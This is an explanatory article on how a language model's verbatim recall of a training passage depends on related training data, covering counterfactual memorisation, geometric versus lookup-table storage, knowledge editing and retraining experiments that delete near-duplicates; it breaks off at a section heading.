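# How a language model's memory of a text depends on related training data

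## What does it mean for a model's memory of a text to depend on other texts?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models are trained on very large collections of documents, and they can sometimes reproduce passages from those documents word for word. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this behaviour. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) prints one of the examples, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 continued a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi trade for several paragraphs with only scattered differences from the original.

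Researchers disagree about how a model remembers a passage. One claim is that it does so through the passage's relations to the rest of the training data, such as other copies of the passage, other reports of the same facts, and other writing on the same subject. If so, deleting this related content should weaken recall of the passage even when the passage itself stays in the training data. The claim needs to be made more precise before it can be tested, because people who make it can mean quite different things.

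### Training, tokens and weights

A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and replaces each token with a number. In the training data used in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), fifty tokens averaged about 25 words.

The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers it combines with the numbers representing the input tokens to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Models have anywhere from millions to many billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the first probabilities are useless. In each training step, the model receives a snippet of a document and computes probabilities for the next token. The training algorithm compares these with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.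 It repeats this step an enormous number of times, shifting the same weights for each new snippet.

After training, the model no longer needs the documents, because its weights hold the combined effect of the updates from all of them. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorisation happens during training. On their account, a reproduced passage is evidence of earlier memorisation, since the information must already be in the weights before anyone types a prompt. But nobody can locate the passage by reading the weights. To find out what a memory depends on, researchers have to change the training data or the weights and measure the effect on recall.

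### Measuring recall

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to produce a training passage word for word when given the words before it. The usual measure is a completion test. As Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes it, the tester gives the model some tokens from a training document and compares the model's continuation with the original. Most testers use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines the test formally. It splits a text x into a prefix p and a suffix s, and counts x as exactly completed if the model produces s when given p, so a single wrong token means failure. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contain a sentence that gives someone's phone number, and the model passes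 if it continues "My phone number is" with the right digits.

Liu and colleagues count a string as extractable only if the model completes it and someone can show that it was in the training data. The second condition is there because models can complete text by guessing. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sequences that count upwards or repeat a phrase, which a model that has learned the pattern can produce perfectly even if they were not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues, also an early source for the finding that frequent repetition strengthens memory, estimated how often guessing succeeds. They gave passages from one model family's training data to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that was trained on the passages.

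Even if a text is known to have been in the training data, a model may complete it by guessing rather than from memory. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a completion is evidence of memory only when compared with the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages, while the false-positive level calibrated on the newer ones was 1.84%, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memory. With 50-token suffixes, the two figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the longer test finds far fewer passages but its results are much more reliable.

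A model that fails to complete a passage may still have information about it in its weights. Carlini and colleagues found that the same 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of their test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Cooper and colleagues found an even wider gap for *The Da Vinci Code* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For 68.5% of the book, the model gave the true wording a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in a later novel by the same author, yet only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. So if recall of a passage falls after an experimenter deletes some training data, the experimenter can safely conclude that the passage has become harder to extract, but not that the weights have lost it.

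### Tracing recall to particular training texts

A completion test examines one finished model, and so it cannot show which documents made the completion possible. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, approached this by comparing models that had trained on a text with models that had not. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is

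mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here x is one text in the full training set D, and S is a random subset of D. A is the training algorithm, so A(S) is the model trained on S, and M(A(S), x) is that model's performance on x. E is the average over random subsets and the randomness in training, and the vertical bar means "given that". The expression is the average performance on x of models that trained on x, minus the average for models that did not.

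Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M. This is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is the true next token, given the true preceding tokens. It is less strict than a completion test, because a model that gets 45 of 50 tokens right scores 0.9 but still fails to complete the passage exactly.

Chance differences between training runs are larger than the effect of one text, so comparing two models whose training data differ by a single text is enough only in theory. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models for each of three collections of documents, each model on a random quarter of about two million texts. Any given text is in about 100 of the training sets and missing from the other 300, so the same 400 models can be used to measure the effect of every text in the collection. Most later researchers cannot afford to do this with models of current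 size, but the definition is still in use. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

Counterfactual influence keeps the comparison and measures performance on a different text, x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

The text that is included or left out is still x. If x′ = x, the formula reduces to mem(x), which is why some researchers call counterfactual memorisation "self-influence".

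An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures relate. Let T be a newspaper's report of a fire on a ferry, and R another newspaper's report of the same fire. Suppose that someone trains 400 models, and that a coin toss decides for each model whether T goes into the training set and another toss decides about R, so that each combination has about 100 models. The average accuracy on T comes out like this:

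| Accuracy on T (invented) | R in the training set | R left out |
|---|---|---|
| T in the training set | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| T left out | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Counterfactual memorisation of T is the difference between the row averages, 0.80 for the upper row and 0.45 for the lower, so mem(T) = 0.35. The influence of R on T is the difference between the column averages, 0.70 and 0.55, so infl(R ⇒ T) = 0.15.

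The influence score of 0.15 averages two cases. When T is absent, R raises accuracy by 0.10, because a model trained on one report of the fire can guess more of another even with no memory of T. When T is present (the upper row), R raises accuracy by 0.20. A claim that the memory of T depends on R is about this second case.

Near-copies make counterfactual memorisation easy to misread. If a text has many near-copies in the collection, leaving it out changes little because the copies remain, so mem(x) is low. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a text's score and its number of near-duplicates, among texts that had any. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the influence of each of 1,500 question-and-answer records on itself and every other record, using 1,000 trained models and the model's prediction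 error in place of accuracy. Records with near-duplicates had an average self-influence of about 0.5, against 1.4 for unique ones. The strongest influence on a unique record was about nine times the second strongest, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. Yet when the models had to answer the questions, their answers to the records with near-duplicates scored about five times as high on a standard measure of text overlap with the true answers. A low mem(x) can therefore mean either that the model barely remembers x or that it remembers x well because of other texts. Some of the influences that Meeus and colleagues measured were negative, so a text can also make another one harder to predict.

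### Kinds of relation and kinds of removal

The target text is the passage whose recall an experimenter measures, and related text is any other training content that shares wording, facts or subject with it. For example, a reprint of the ferry report with a few words changed shares its wording. Researchers detect such overlap by looking for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that the texts share, and they call a copy with some changed tokens a fuzzy duplicate. A rival newspaper's account of the same fire, in its own words, shares facts. An article on fire safety at sea that never mentions this ferry shares only the subject.

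Evidence about one kind of relation between texts doesn't carry over to another. In the pairs of texts that Zhang and colleagues print, influence falls as the wording diverges, from 0.378 for two copies of one article at nearly the same web address, to 0.121 for two websites' versions of one Associated Press story, to 0.036 for two outlets' reports of the same turkey recall. Below 0.02, they could see no relation between the texts. Overlapping words could usually explain the strong influences. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show strong influence between texts that share meaning but no wording, but they didn't test this, and their own models had only about 112 million weights. They also saw low influence between pages built from a common template, because many similar pages split the effect among them. Removing all the related texts at once could therefore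 have a large effect even when the influence of each one is near zero.

For each passage, Prashanth and colleagues separately count exact duplicates, close matches in wording and "semantic matches", which are passages that a second model, built to compare meanings, scores as similar. Counting these separately is useful, but the similarity score does not distinguish passages that share facts from passages that only share a subject.

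Researchers disagree about whether a near-duplicate of the target text counts as related text or as the target itself. Liu and colleagues use an n-gram definition, under which a text belongs to the training data if it shares at least one run of n tokens with a training document. A short shared phrase is enough when n is small, but only an exact copy counts when n equals the length of the text. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-duplicate is in effect the text itself, since the model has been trained on the content, and they fault Liu and colleagues for treating some texts with near-duplicates in the training data as unseen. The dispute is partly about labels, but the choice of label determines whether an experimenter has shown that a model can recite a deleted text from related texts or has only failed to delete the text.

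"Removal" has two meanings too. In a data ablation, researchers retrain the model without the chosen data and compare the result with the original. In unlearning, they alter a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned the data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, call retraining the current gold standard but acknowledge that it won't suit every practical case. Retraining shows whether the related text helped the memory form, while unlearning shows whether an existing memory survives a change to weights it may share with the removed content. A memory might need related text while it forms but not afterwards, so retraining would weaken it and a precise unlearning method would leave it intact. An imprecise unlearning method could damage a memory that retraining would leave intact, along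 with everything else nearby.

### Three strengths of the claim

In its weak form, the claim is that recalling a text uses weights that other content uses too. Stanford AI Lab reports a version of this, that verbatim memorisation is "intertwined with the LM's general capabilities". Taken literally, the weak form can hardly be false, since every prompt passes through many of the same weights. To be informative, it must specify how much is shared and whether anyone can disturb one body of knowledge without disturbing the other. It also predicts little about the effect of deleting training data, since a model could use its general grasp of English to recite a passage about a ferry fire without needing any other text about ferries.

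The middle form predicts that removing related text lowers recall of the target more than removing the same amount of random text. Texts can be related by wording, facts or subject, so the prediction can hold for fuzzy duplicates but fail for articles on the same subject. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the view that models patch memories together from partly overlapping sequences in the training data. That view supports the middle form for shared wording but doesn't settle whether it holds for shared facts or subject.

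The strong form is that the weights hold no text separately, so every memory consists of its connections to other content. One clear exception would disprove this, such as a passage that a model still recites after training without anything related to it, or one that researchers can remove from the weights without changing anything else. A large average effect of the middle kind would make the strong form more believable but would fall well short of establishing it, because many memories could depend on related text while some do not.

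### The design that tests the middle form

An experimenter can keep or remove the target, and keep or remove the related text. That makes four cells.

| | Related text kept | Related text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Target kept | The ordinary model | Does recall of the target fall? |
| Target removed | Can the model produce the target from its relatives alone? | How much of the target can a model guess? |

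Testing the middle form requires comparing the ordinary model with the upper-right cell, where the target stays in the training data and the related text is removed. Liu and colleagues work in the lower-left cell. They train a model, find passages that it completes, delete those passages and train again from scratch. This tests whether the remaining text is enough to produce a missing target, not whether it helps the model retain a target that it has seen. Related text might do the first and add nothing when the target is present, or it might be useless alone and still help with retention.

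The upper-right cell needs a control. Removing related text shrinks the training data, which may make the model somewhat worse at predicting everything, including the target. It also makes each remaining document a larger share of the data, which could improve recall of the target. The order of the snippets and the random variation in training change too. To separate these effects from the effect of the relation itself, the experimenter trains another model with the target kept and the same number of tokens removed at random from unrelated text. Both versions should contain the same number of copies of the target, and each needs several training runs.

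Suppose, again with invented accuracies, that R is the whole press coverage of the ferry fire and that removing it lowers accuracy on T from 0.90 to 0.70. If removing the same amount of random text lowers accuracy to 0.87, then 0.17 of the fall is due to the relation between R and T. If random removal lowers it to 0.71, nearly all of the fall came from having less data. Zhang and colleagues get much the same control for single texts without extra work, because their random subsets are all about the same size, so other text replaces whatever is left out. Someone who deletes a whole subject has to add the control deliberately.

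An experiment by Borkar and colleagues shows how a control can change the interpretation of a result. They continued training an existing model on text with email addresses scattered through it, and found that some addresses became extractable only after further training on other text. When they deleted passages that overlapped with the names in such addresses from that further training, all but 10 of 177 addresses stopped being extractable. This result alone may overstate the dependence on related text, because changing the text also made addresses unextractable in most trials of a smaller test. In that test, they repeated the further training with fresh text from the same source, for four addresses and seven trials each, and the addresses became extractable in only 35.7% of the trials. The loss after the targeted deletion is still larger, about 94% against 64%, but the two figures come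 from different sets of addresses, and replacing text is different from removing it. Deleting the same amount of text at random and testing the same 177 addresses would have given a cleaner comparison.

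## How could a network store a text through its relations?

A retraining experiment can show that a model's recall of a text depends on related text, but not what in the network causes this dependence. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) is perhaps the earliest explicit statement of the view that language models assemble memories from overlapping wording. Several kinds of storage would be consistent with this view.

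Later the same year, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, made a similar claim about facts, blaming the side effects of editing a model's knowledge on "the entangled, compressed nature of factual storage". Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give the most definite version in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They describe a kind of storage in which associations are interdependent, and suggest that this could limit knowledge editing and unlearning. They credit parts of the idea to earlier work, including a proof by Saxe and colleagues that a simple two-layer network learns its associations in factorised form.

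### A lookup table in the weights

A vector is a list of numbers. A network holds one for each token, and training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights. We write φ(u) for the vector of an entity u. To take the dot product of two vectors, you multiply their corresponding numbers and add up the results. The dot product is large when long vectors point the same way and zero when they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

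Associative memory is the storage of each association as a separate entry in a lookup table held in the weights. Suppose a model has to learn that a certain ferry, u, goes with its home port, v. The score it gives to v when it receives u is

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v), where W = Σ φ(a) φ(b)ᵀ

W is the sum of the terms φ(a)φ(b)ᵀ for all stored pairs (a, b), and each term is a grid of numbers that holds one pair. The raised T turns φ(b) from a column of numbers into a row, so that multiplying φ(a) by it gives a grid. If all the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, multiplying φ(u) by W cancels every pair that doesn't start with u. What remains is φ(v), so v scores 1 and an entity never paired with u scores 0. Subtracting a pair's term deletes that pair and leaves every other score unchanged.

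In this ideal table, no memory depends on any other. The vectors carry no information about what goes with what. Random vectors would work, since long ones are nearly orthogonal.

The trouble is that a space with d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions, and a language model may have to store far more associations than that. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, work out what happens then. They call the first member of each pair a key, k, and the second a value, v. Looking up key i in the table S of all pairs gives

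S kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢᵀkᵢ) + Σ vⱼ (kⱼᵀkᵢ), with the sum over all j ≠ i

The first term is the stored value, and the second is noise. Every other pair contributes to the noise in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key being looked up. With N pairs of random vectors in d dimensions, the squared size of the noise is about N/d times that of the stored value. A thousand pairs in a thousand dimensions therefore produce noise about as large as the stored value.

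Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose attention layers carry information between positions in the text and whose feed-forward layers process each position separately. Zhong and colleagues apply this idea to transformers by treating the feed-forward layers as the long-term table, and they estimate that the noise there is about half as large, N/2d. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites further theory by Cabannes and colleagues on how correlated vectors and token frequencies affect this interference.

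This noise makes it harder to interpret experiments on near-copies. Suppose that the ferry report and a near-copy both mention the ferry's home port, and that the keys for the words just before the port's name have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. If both texts name the same port, that port scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and removing the near-copy lowers its score to 1. If the near-copy names a different port, the correct port scores 1 and the other scores 0.9, and removing the near-copy eliminates the other port's score. So even in a lookup table, near-copies can help or hurt recall. If recall drops after someone deletes near-copies, that would support the middle form of the claim for shared wording, but it wouldn't show that the model stores texts through their relations.

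### Storage in the positions of vectors

Geometric memory is the storage of associations in the positions of entities' vectors, so that each position reflects many associations. The table W disappears from the score:

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ φ(v)

The vectors can no longer be random, because training has to arrange them so that entities that go together have a large dot product. The ferry's vector must have a large dot product with the vectors of its port, its owner and its captain, while the port's vector must also have one with the vector of every other ship that docks there. Changing one vector changes its dot product with every other entity's vector.

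The associations form a graph, which is a set of entities, called nodes, with links between some of them. The graph's adjacency matrix is a grid with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Geometric memory factorises this matrix by replacing it with one vector per node. The dot products of these vectors reproduce the grid, usually only approximately. Because of the approximation, entities that never appeared together also get scores, which reflect how many steps apart they are in the graph.

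Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for this with a task that a lookup table should fail. They built path-star graphs, in which thousands of separate chains of equal length run outwards from one root. They trained a model on every link in both directions, as two-token examples, so that it had to memorise the graph in its weights. The model also had to name the first node after the root when given the node at the far end of a chain. They trained it on this second task with 75% of the chains and tested it on the rest. With 10,000 chains, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

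A model with only a lookup table would have to find the node before the end node, then the one before that, and so on back to the root, all before producing its first token. Training gave it no feedback on these intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the effort of learning such a procedure should grow exponentially with the chain's length, because almost-right procedures score no better than wrong ones.

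Yet both a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, learned to do it. On the study's large graphs, which had up to about 50,000 nodes and path lengths from 5 to 10, accuracy on unseen chains was either perfect or far above chance. When the graph was in the prompt instead, transformers stayed at chance even with only 2 to 20 chains. They also failed the version with memorised links when the experimenters froze the vectors at their starting values, which fits the idea that the models relied on training those vectors to solve the task.

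The vectors are more direct evidence. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured the angle between the vector for the end node of each chain and the vector for the first node of every chain. Vectors from the same chain pointed in more similar directions than vectors from different chains, even on test chains, where the two nodes had never appeared together in training. The pattern also appeared in a transformer trained only on the links, without any path questions. After brief training on path questions for some chains, that model did well on the others.

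In smaller experiments, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used graphs including a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 15 nodes. Three-dimensional plots of the learned vectors resembled the original graphs. They warn that the plotting method can create some of this resemblance, so they also compared the angles between the vectors for all pairs of nodes. These angles tracked the number of steps between the nodes.

### Why the geometry is hard to explain

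Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested and rejected several versions of the idea that networks arrange their vectors this way because they have to, or because it is easier. The path questions don't force the arrangement, since it appears without them. A lack of room for a lookup table doesn't force it either, since the small networks memorised every link as a table when their vectors were frozen at random values with one trainable layer in between.

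The lookup table is also quicker to learn than the geometric arrangement. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network formed a table in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. The geometry doesn't save much space either. For a graph with about as many links as nodes, a lookup table is at most twice as complex, whether measured in bits or by the size of the weights.

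Noroozizadeh and colleagues draw their partial explanation from a simplified network that has only the vectors and no layer in between, so it cannot form an ordinary lookup table. During training, its vectors settled onto a few of the graph's top eigenvectors, patterns that capture the graph's large-scale shape. This happened even with 100 dimensions, many more than the graph had nodes, so lack of room was not the cause here either. The transformer's arrangement was less tidy. The researchers conjecture that it mixes geometry with a lookup table, and say it is unclear how to separate the two in a network with many layers. They also accept that a lookup table is enough to account for unrelated facts, and that the geometric view seems necessary only when facts become interdependent.

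This last concession is relevant to the strong form of the claim, that the weights store no text separately. A model that stores linked facts by position and isolated facts in a table would contradict this strong form.

### What deletion does to a geometric store

A small calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows what a geometric store predicts when someone removes related content. An eigenvector of an adjacency matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks when it multiplies the list. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ, and the top eigenvector is the one with the largest λ. Suppose that a network keeps only this one. If e(u) is the number for node u, then

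score(u, v) = λ e(u) e(v)

which is a geometric memory with a single number per node, φ(u) = √λ e(u).

Three entities A, B and C might all be linked to each other, like a ferry, its port and its owner. The top eigenvalue of this triangle is 2, and each node's number in the matching eigenvector is 0.577, so the link A–B scores 2 × 0.577 × 0.577 = 0.67. Deleting the link B–C and recomputing the store from scratch, as in a data ablation, lowers the eigenvalue to 1.414, raises A's number to 0.707 and lowers B's and C's to 0.5. A–B then scores 1.414 × 0.707 × 0.5 = 0.50, a quarter less than before, although the link itself is unchanged.

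In a chain A–B–C–D, the eigenvalue is 1.618 and the eigenvector entries are 0.372 for the end nodes and 0.602 for the middle ones, so A–B scores 0.36. Deleting C–D leaves the chain A–B–C, in which A–B scores 0.50, so this time the deletion makes the memory stronger.

| Deleted link | Pair | Score before, one eigenvector | Score after, one eigenvector | Lookup table, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
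| B–C in the triangle | A–B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 and 1 |
| B–C in the triangle | B–C | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1 and 0 |
| C–D in the chain | A–B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1 and 1 |
| C–D in the chain | B–C | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1 and 1 |
| C–D in the chain | A–C (never linked) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0 and 0 |

The difference comes from where each pair lies in the graph. A single eigenvector has its largest values in the best-connected part. In the triangle, C supports the link between A and B because it is linked to both. In the longer chain, the best-connected part is the link B–C, and A is at the edge. Removing D puts B at the centre, which helps A–B and hurts B–C. So if a network stores text through its relations, recall should depend on related content, but whether removing that content helps or hurts depends on how the links are arranged. The same deletion can help one memory and hurt another.

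Removing unrelated content can also change a pair's score. If we add a separate pair, E–F, to the triangle, with no links to anything else, the top eigenvector is zero at both E and F, so the pair scores 0. If we then delete the whole triangle, E–F scores 0.50. An experimenter who removed the triangle would see a large effect from content unrelated to the target, which is another reason to include a control that removes random text.

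The deleted link B–C still scores 0.35 because B and C both keep their links to A. Something similar happens in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as vectors for entities and relations. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that after such a system unlearns facts, they come back during ordinary further training, through the vectors of entities they share with the remaining data, and that they come back more strongly than in a system retrained without them.

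This effect depends on how many eigenvectors the network keeps. If it also keeps the chain's second eigenvector, A–B scores 0.50 both before and after the deletion, so the improvement disappears. If it keeps all the eigenvectors, including those with negative eigenvalues, it reproduces the adjacency matrix exactly, and A–B scores 1 regardless of the other links. The score's dependence on other links therefore comes from compression, and nobody knows how strongly a large language model compresses the associations in a given text.

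A score can also change without changing what the model produces. In the triangle, the A–B score falls to 0.50, but A is still the best answer when starting from B, since C scores only 0.35. In the chain, starting from A before the deletion gives a tie between B, the true answer, and C, which was never linked to A. After the deletion, B scores clearly higher. (This ignores a node's score with itself, which networks can learn to suppress.) A completion test would detect the change in the chain but might miss the one in the triangle.

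### Many facts in one vector

The path-star graph has only one kind of link, but facts about a person come in many kinds, such as birthplace, occupation and language. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied how one vector could hold all of them. They invented 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations, and for each relation they randomly matched every subject with a different attribute from a shared list. They trained a one-layer transformer to name the attribute for a given subject and relation.

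Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the subject's vector is a superposition of its attributes, the sum of one component for each fact. The feed-forward block, or MLP, selects among these components. When the model receives a subject and the relation "birthplace", the MLP lets the birthplace component through and suppresses the others. They prove that this can work with surprisingly short vectors, whose length grows only as the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

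Trained networks appeared to do much the same. When training could change the vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for the network to memorise all the facts, for every number of relations tested. With the subjects' vectors frozen at random values, it needed 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations. A simple linear calculation could also recover each attribute almost perfectly from the learned vectors, given enough dimensions. The same calculation did no better than chance on the frozen vectors, so the network must have stored those facts elsewhere in its weights.

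To test what the MLP had learned, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the whole trained network and drew a new set of random facts. For each subject, they calculated a vector that would encode its new attributes in the format the network already used, and replaced the old vector with it. Without retraining, the network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that worked as a table of the old facts could not have done this. The limitation is that the network did not learn the new vectors itself.

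These results give mixed evidence that memories depend on each other. Every fact passes through the same selector, so damage to the selector should affect all of them, consistent with the weak form of the claim. But the selector also works for facts it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't need any particular fact to be in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues also altered one component of a subject's representation to change the model's answer for one relation, with little effect on its answers for the others. If a vector has enough dimensions, it can hold several facts about the same subject and keep them separable.

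Facts about a subject interfere with one another when the vector that stores them has too few dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions. In 78% to 84% of their errors, the models gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if they had given a person's employer instead of her birthplace. Random errors would be of this kind only 0.37% of the time. In one comparison at similar accuracy, such mistakes made up 84% of the errors with learned vectors and 39% with frozen ones. Removing some facts about a subject from such a crowded vector should make the rest easier to recall, although Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this.

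Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same structure in five existing language models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Using facts from Wikipedia that the models had already learned, they trained a linear function to predict the answer from the model's internal vector for the subject. It ranked the right answer first for 53–55% of facts in the three models they tested this way, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The signal was strongest about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The vectors therefore contain information about the answer in a simple form, but this is a correlation, and the researchers say they have established the causal mechanism only in the small models.

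### What an edit does to the arrangement

Nishi and colleagues changed a fact in a trained network and measured the damage. They arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of steps around the circles. In each order, each entity is related to its neighbours up to four steps away in both directions. The facts therefore constrain one another. If B comes right after A, then A comes right before B, and whatever comes right after B is two steps after A. The trained model's internal vectors formed a ring. It recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the order, and could infer relations that the experimenters had held back from training.

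They then used ROME, a knowledge-editing method that calculates a change to a model's feed-forward weights, to give one entity a false neighbour. The damage depended on how far the false neighbour was from the true one. In a circular order, a distance of one step reduced recall of the facts that the method was supposed to preserve by about 2 percentage points. At two steps recall fell by 67 points, and at three or four by about 75. Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced recall by about 22 points on average.

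To measure what had happened inside, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after each edit:

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the grid of distances in the original model, D* is the grid after the edit, and the double bars give the overall size of a grid. An R of zero means the distances haven't changed. For the preserved order, R averaged 1.8 after one-step edits and 27.3 after four-step edits. Models with more distorted vectors also recalled less, and for the corrective edits R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering". They consider a causal link likely but don't claim to have proved it.

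After corrective edits, recall fell by 22.0 points in the order that contained the edited fact, and by 22.6 and 21.8 points in the other two, which the experimenters had generated independently. This pattern doesn't quite fit the common interpretation of their results, that facts depend on related facts. If relations between facts determined the damage, recall should have fallen most in the edited order. All three orders involve the same entities, so shared vectors could still be the cause. But the result supports the weak form of the claim, that memories share weights, better than the middle form. An edit also differs from removing related text and retraining, because it inserts a contradiction.

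Ravfogel and colleagues' changes may have been more selective because the two teams intervened in different places. Changing a subject's own representation affects that subject, while changing the feed-forward weights could disturb a mechanism that every subject uses. This would explain why editing a single fact can do so much harm even if the facts themselves are stored fairly separately, but nobody has tested the explanation on the two tasks side by side.

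Nishi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B. They made 36 edits to its knowledge of the months, such as changing the month that comes eight months after January from September to August. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring of month vectors lost its shape, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

### From pairs to passages

None of this research studied a memorised passage. The evidence for geometric memory comes mostly from symbolic tasks, in which each entity is a single token and the experimenters know every link. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and mid-sized models from scratch, and they consider the step to natural language far from trivial, because names can span several tokens and writers express relations in many ways. Ravfogel and colleagues chose random facts because they are the hardest to compress, but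 knowing one random fact doesn't help in guessing another. Two newspapers' accounts of the same ferry fire overlap heavily, so a network might store them quite differently from random facts. Experiments that look for separate storage in trained language models, such as Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature*, start from real memorised text.

A list of word pairs also couldn't reproduce a long passage, because "the" may occur dozens of times in the ferry report with a different word after it each time. One can still describe recall as a series of pairs, each linking all the words so far to the next token. But the model doesn't keep a ready-made vector for "all the words so far". Its layers compute one from the text at every step, using what the model has learned from all its training data. We don't know whether those vectors form anything like the ring or the path-star pattern.

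An effect on single associations would also show up differently depending on the length of the passage. If a model samples its tokens and gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, it reproduces 50 tokens exactly about 61% of the time. At 0.95 per token, it does so about 8% of the time. A small drop in the probability of each correct token could therefore prevent most verbatim recall. With greedy decoding, the same drop might change nothing, as long as the correct token remained the most probable one at every step.

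## Can a model still recite a text that was deleted while related texts stayed?

Liu and colleagues used real web passages rather than invented graphs or single facts. They asked whether a model can recite a passage that was not in its training data, using only the rest of that data. In the two-by-two design, this is the cell where the target is removed and the related text remains.

### Deleting passages and training again

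They trained four models built like OpenAI's GPT-2, with between 350 million and 2.8 billion weights, each on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did so for 76,648 documents and the largest for 175,813. They used these 50-token openings as the passages to delete.

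To delete them, Liu and colleagues moved a 50-token window along the training data and cut out the window's contents wherever they shared a run of n tokens with any passage on the list. They made four such filters, with different values of n. For each filter, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, the results were:

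| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens deleted | Fewest changed tokens that can protect a copy | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 0.05% | 1 | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 2 | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 5 | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 10 | 1.1% |

The third column, which is simple arithmetic, shows how weak exact deletion is. It would leave in the training data a reprint of the ferry report with one word changed in the middle of the passage. A copy gets past the 10-token filter only if it has at least five changed tokens, spaced so that no ten in a row match.

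The other model sizes gave similar figures. After exact deletion, the smallest model still completed 48% of its passages and the other three completed 40–41%. After the 5-token filter, the shares ranged from 1.0% to 1.8%. Using longer passages made little difference. With 100-token passages, 43% could still be completed after exact deletion.

These figures include only perfect completions. Also counting those within ten token insertions, deletions or replacements of the original raises the share from 40% to 61% after exact deletion, but only from 1.1% to 2.2% after the 5-token filter, so the strict filter left few near misses.

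The loss of training data is unlikely to explain by itself why the strict filters reduce completions. The 10-token filter removed only 1.6% of the tokens, yet the share of passages still completed fell to 2.6%. Removing so little text could hardly have this effect unless the completions relied on the text that was removed. The 5-token filter is weaker evidence because it removed almost a third of the training data, and Liu and colleagues report no model trained with a third removed at random for comparison.

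Chance partly determines which passages a model can still complete. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-weight model five times on the data without exact copies. It completed between 40% and 44% of the passages each time, but only 23% in all five runs. The second of these models completed 82% of the passages that the first did. A model retrained on the full data would presumably have lost some passages too, so deletion probably doesn't account for all of the missing 60%.

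### What the survivors were

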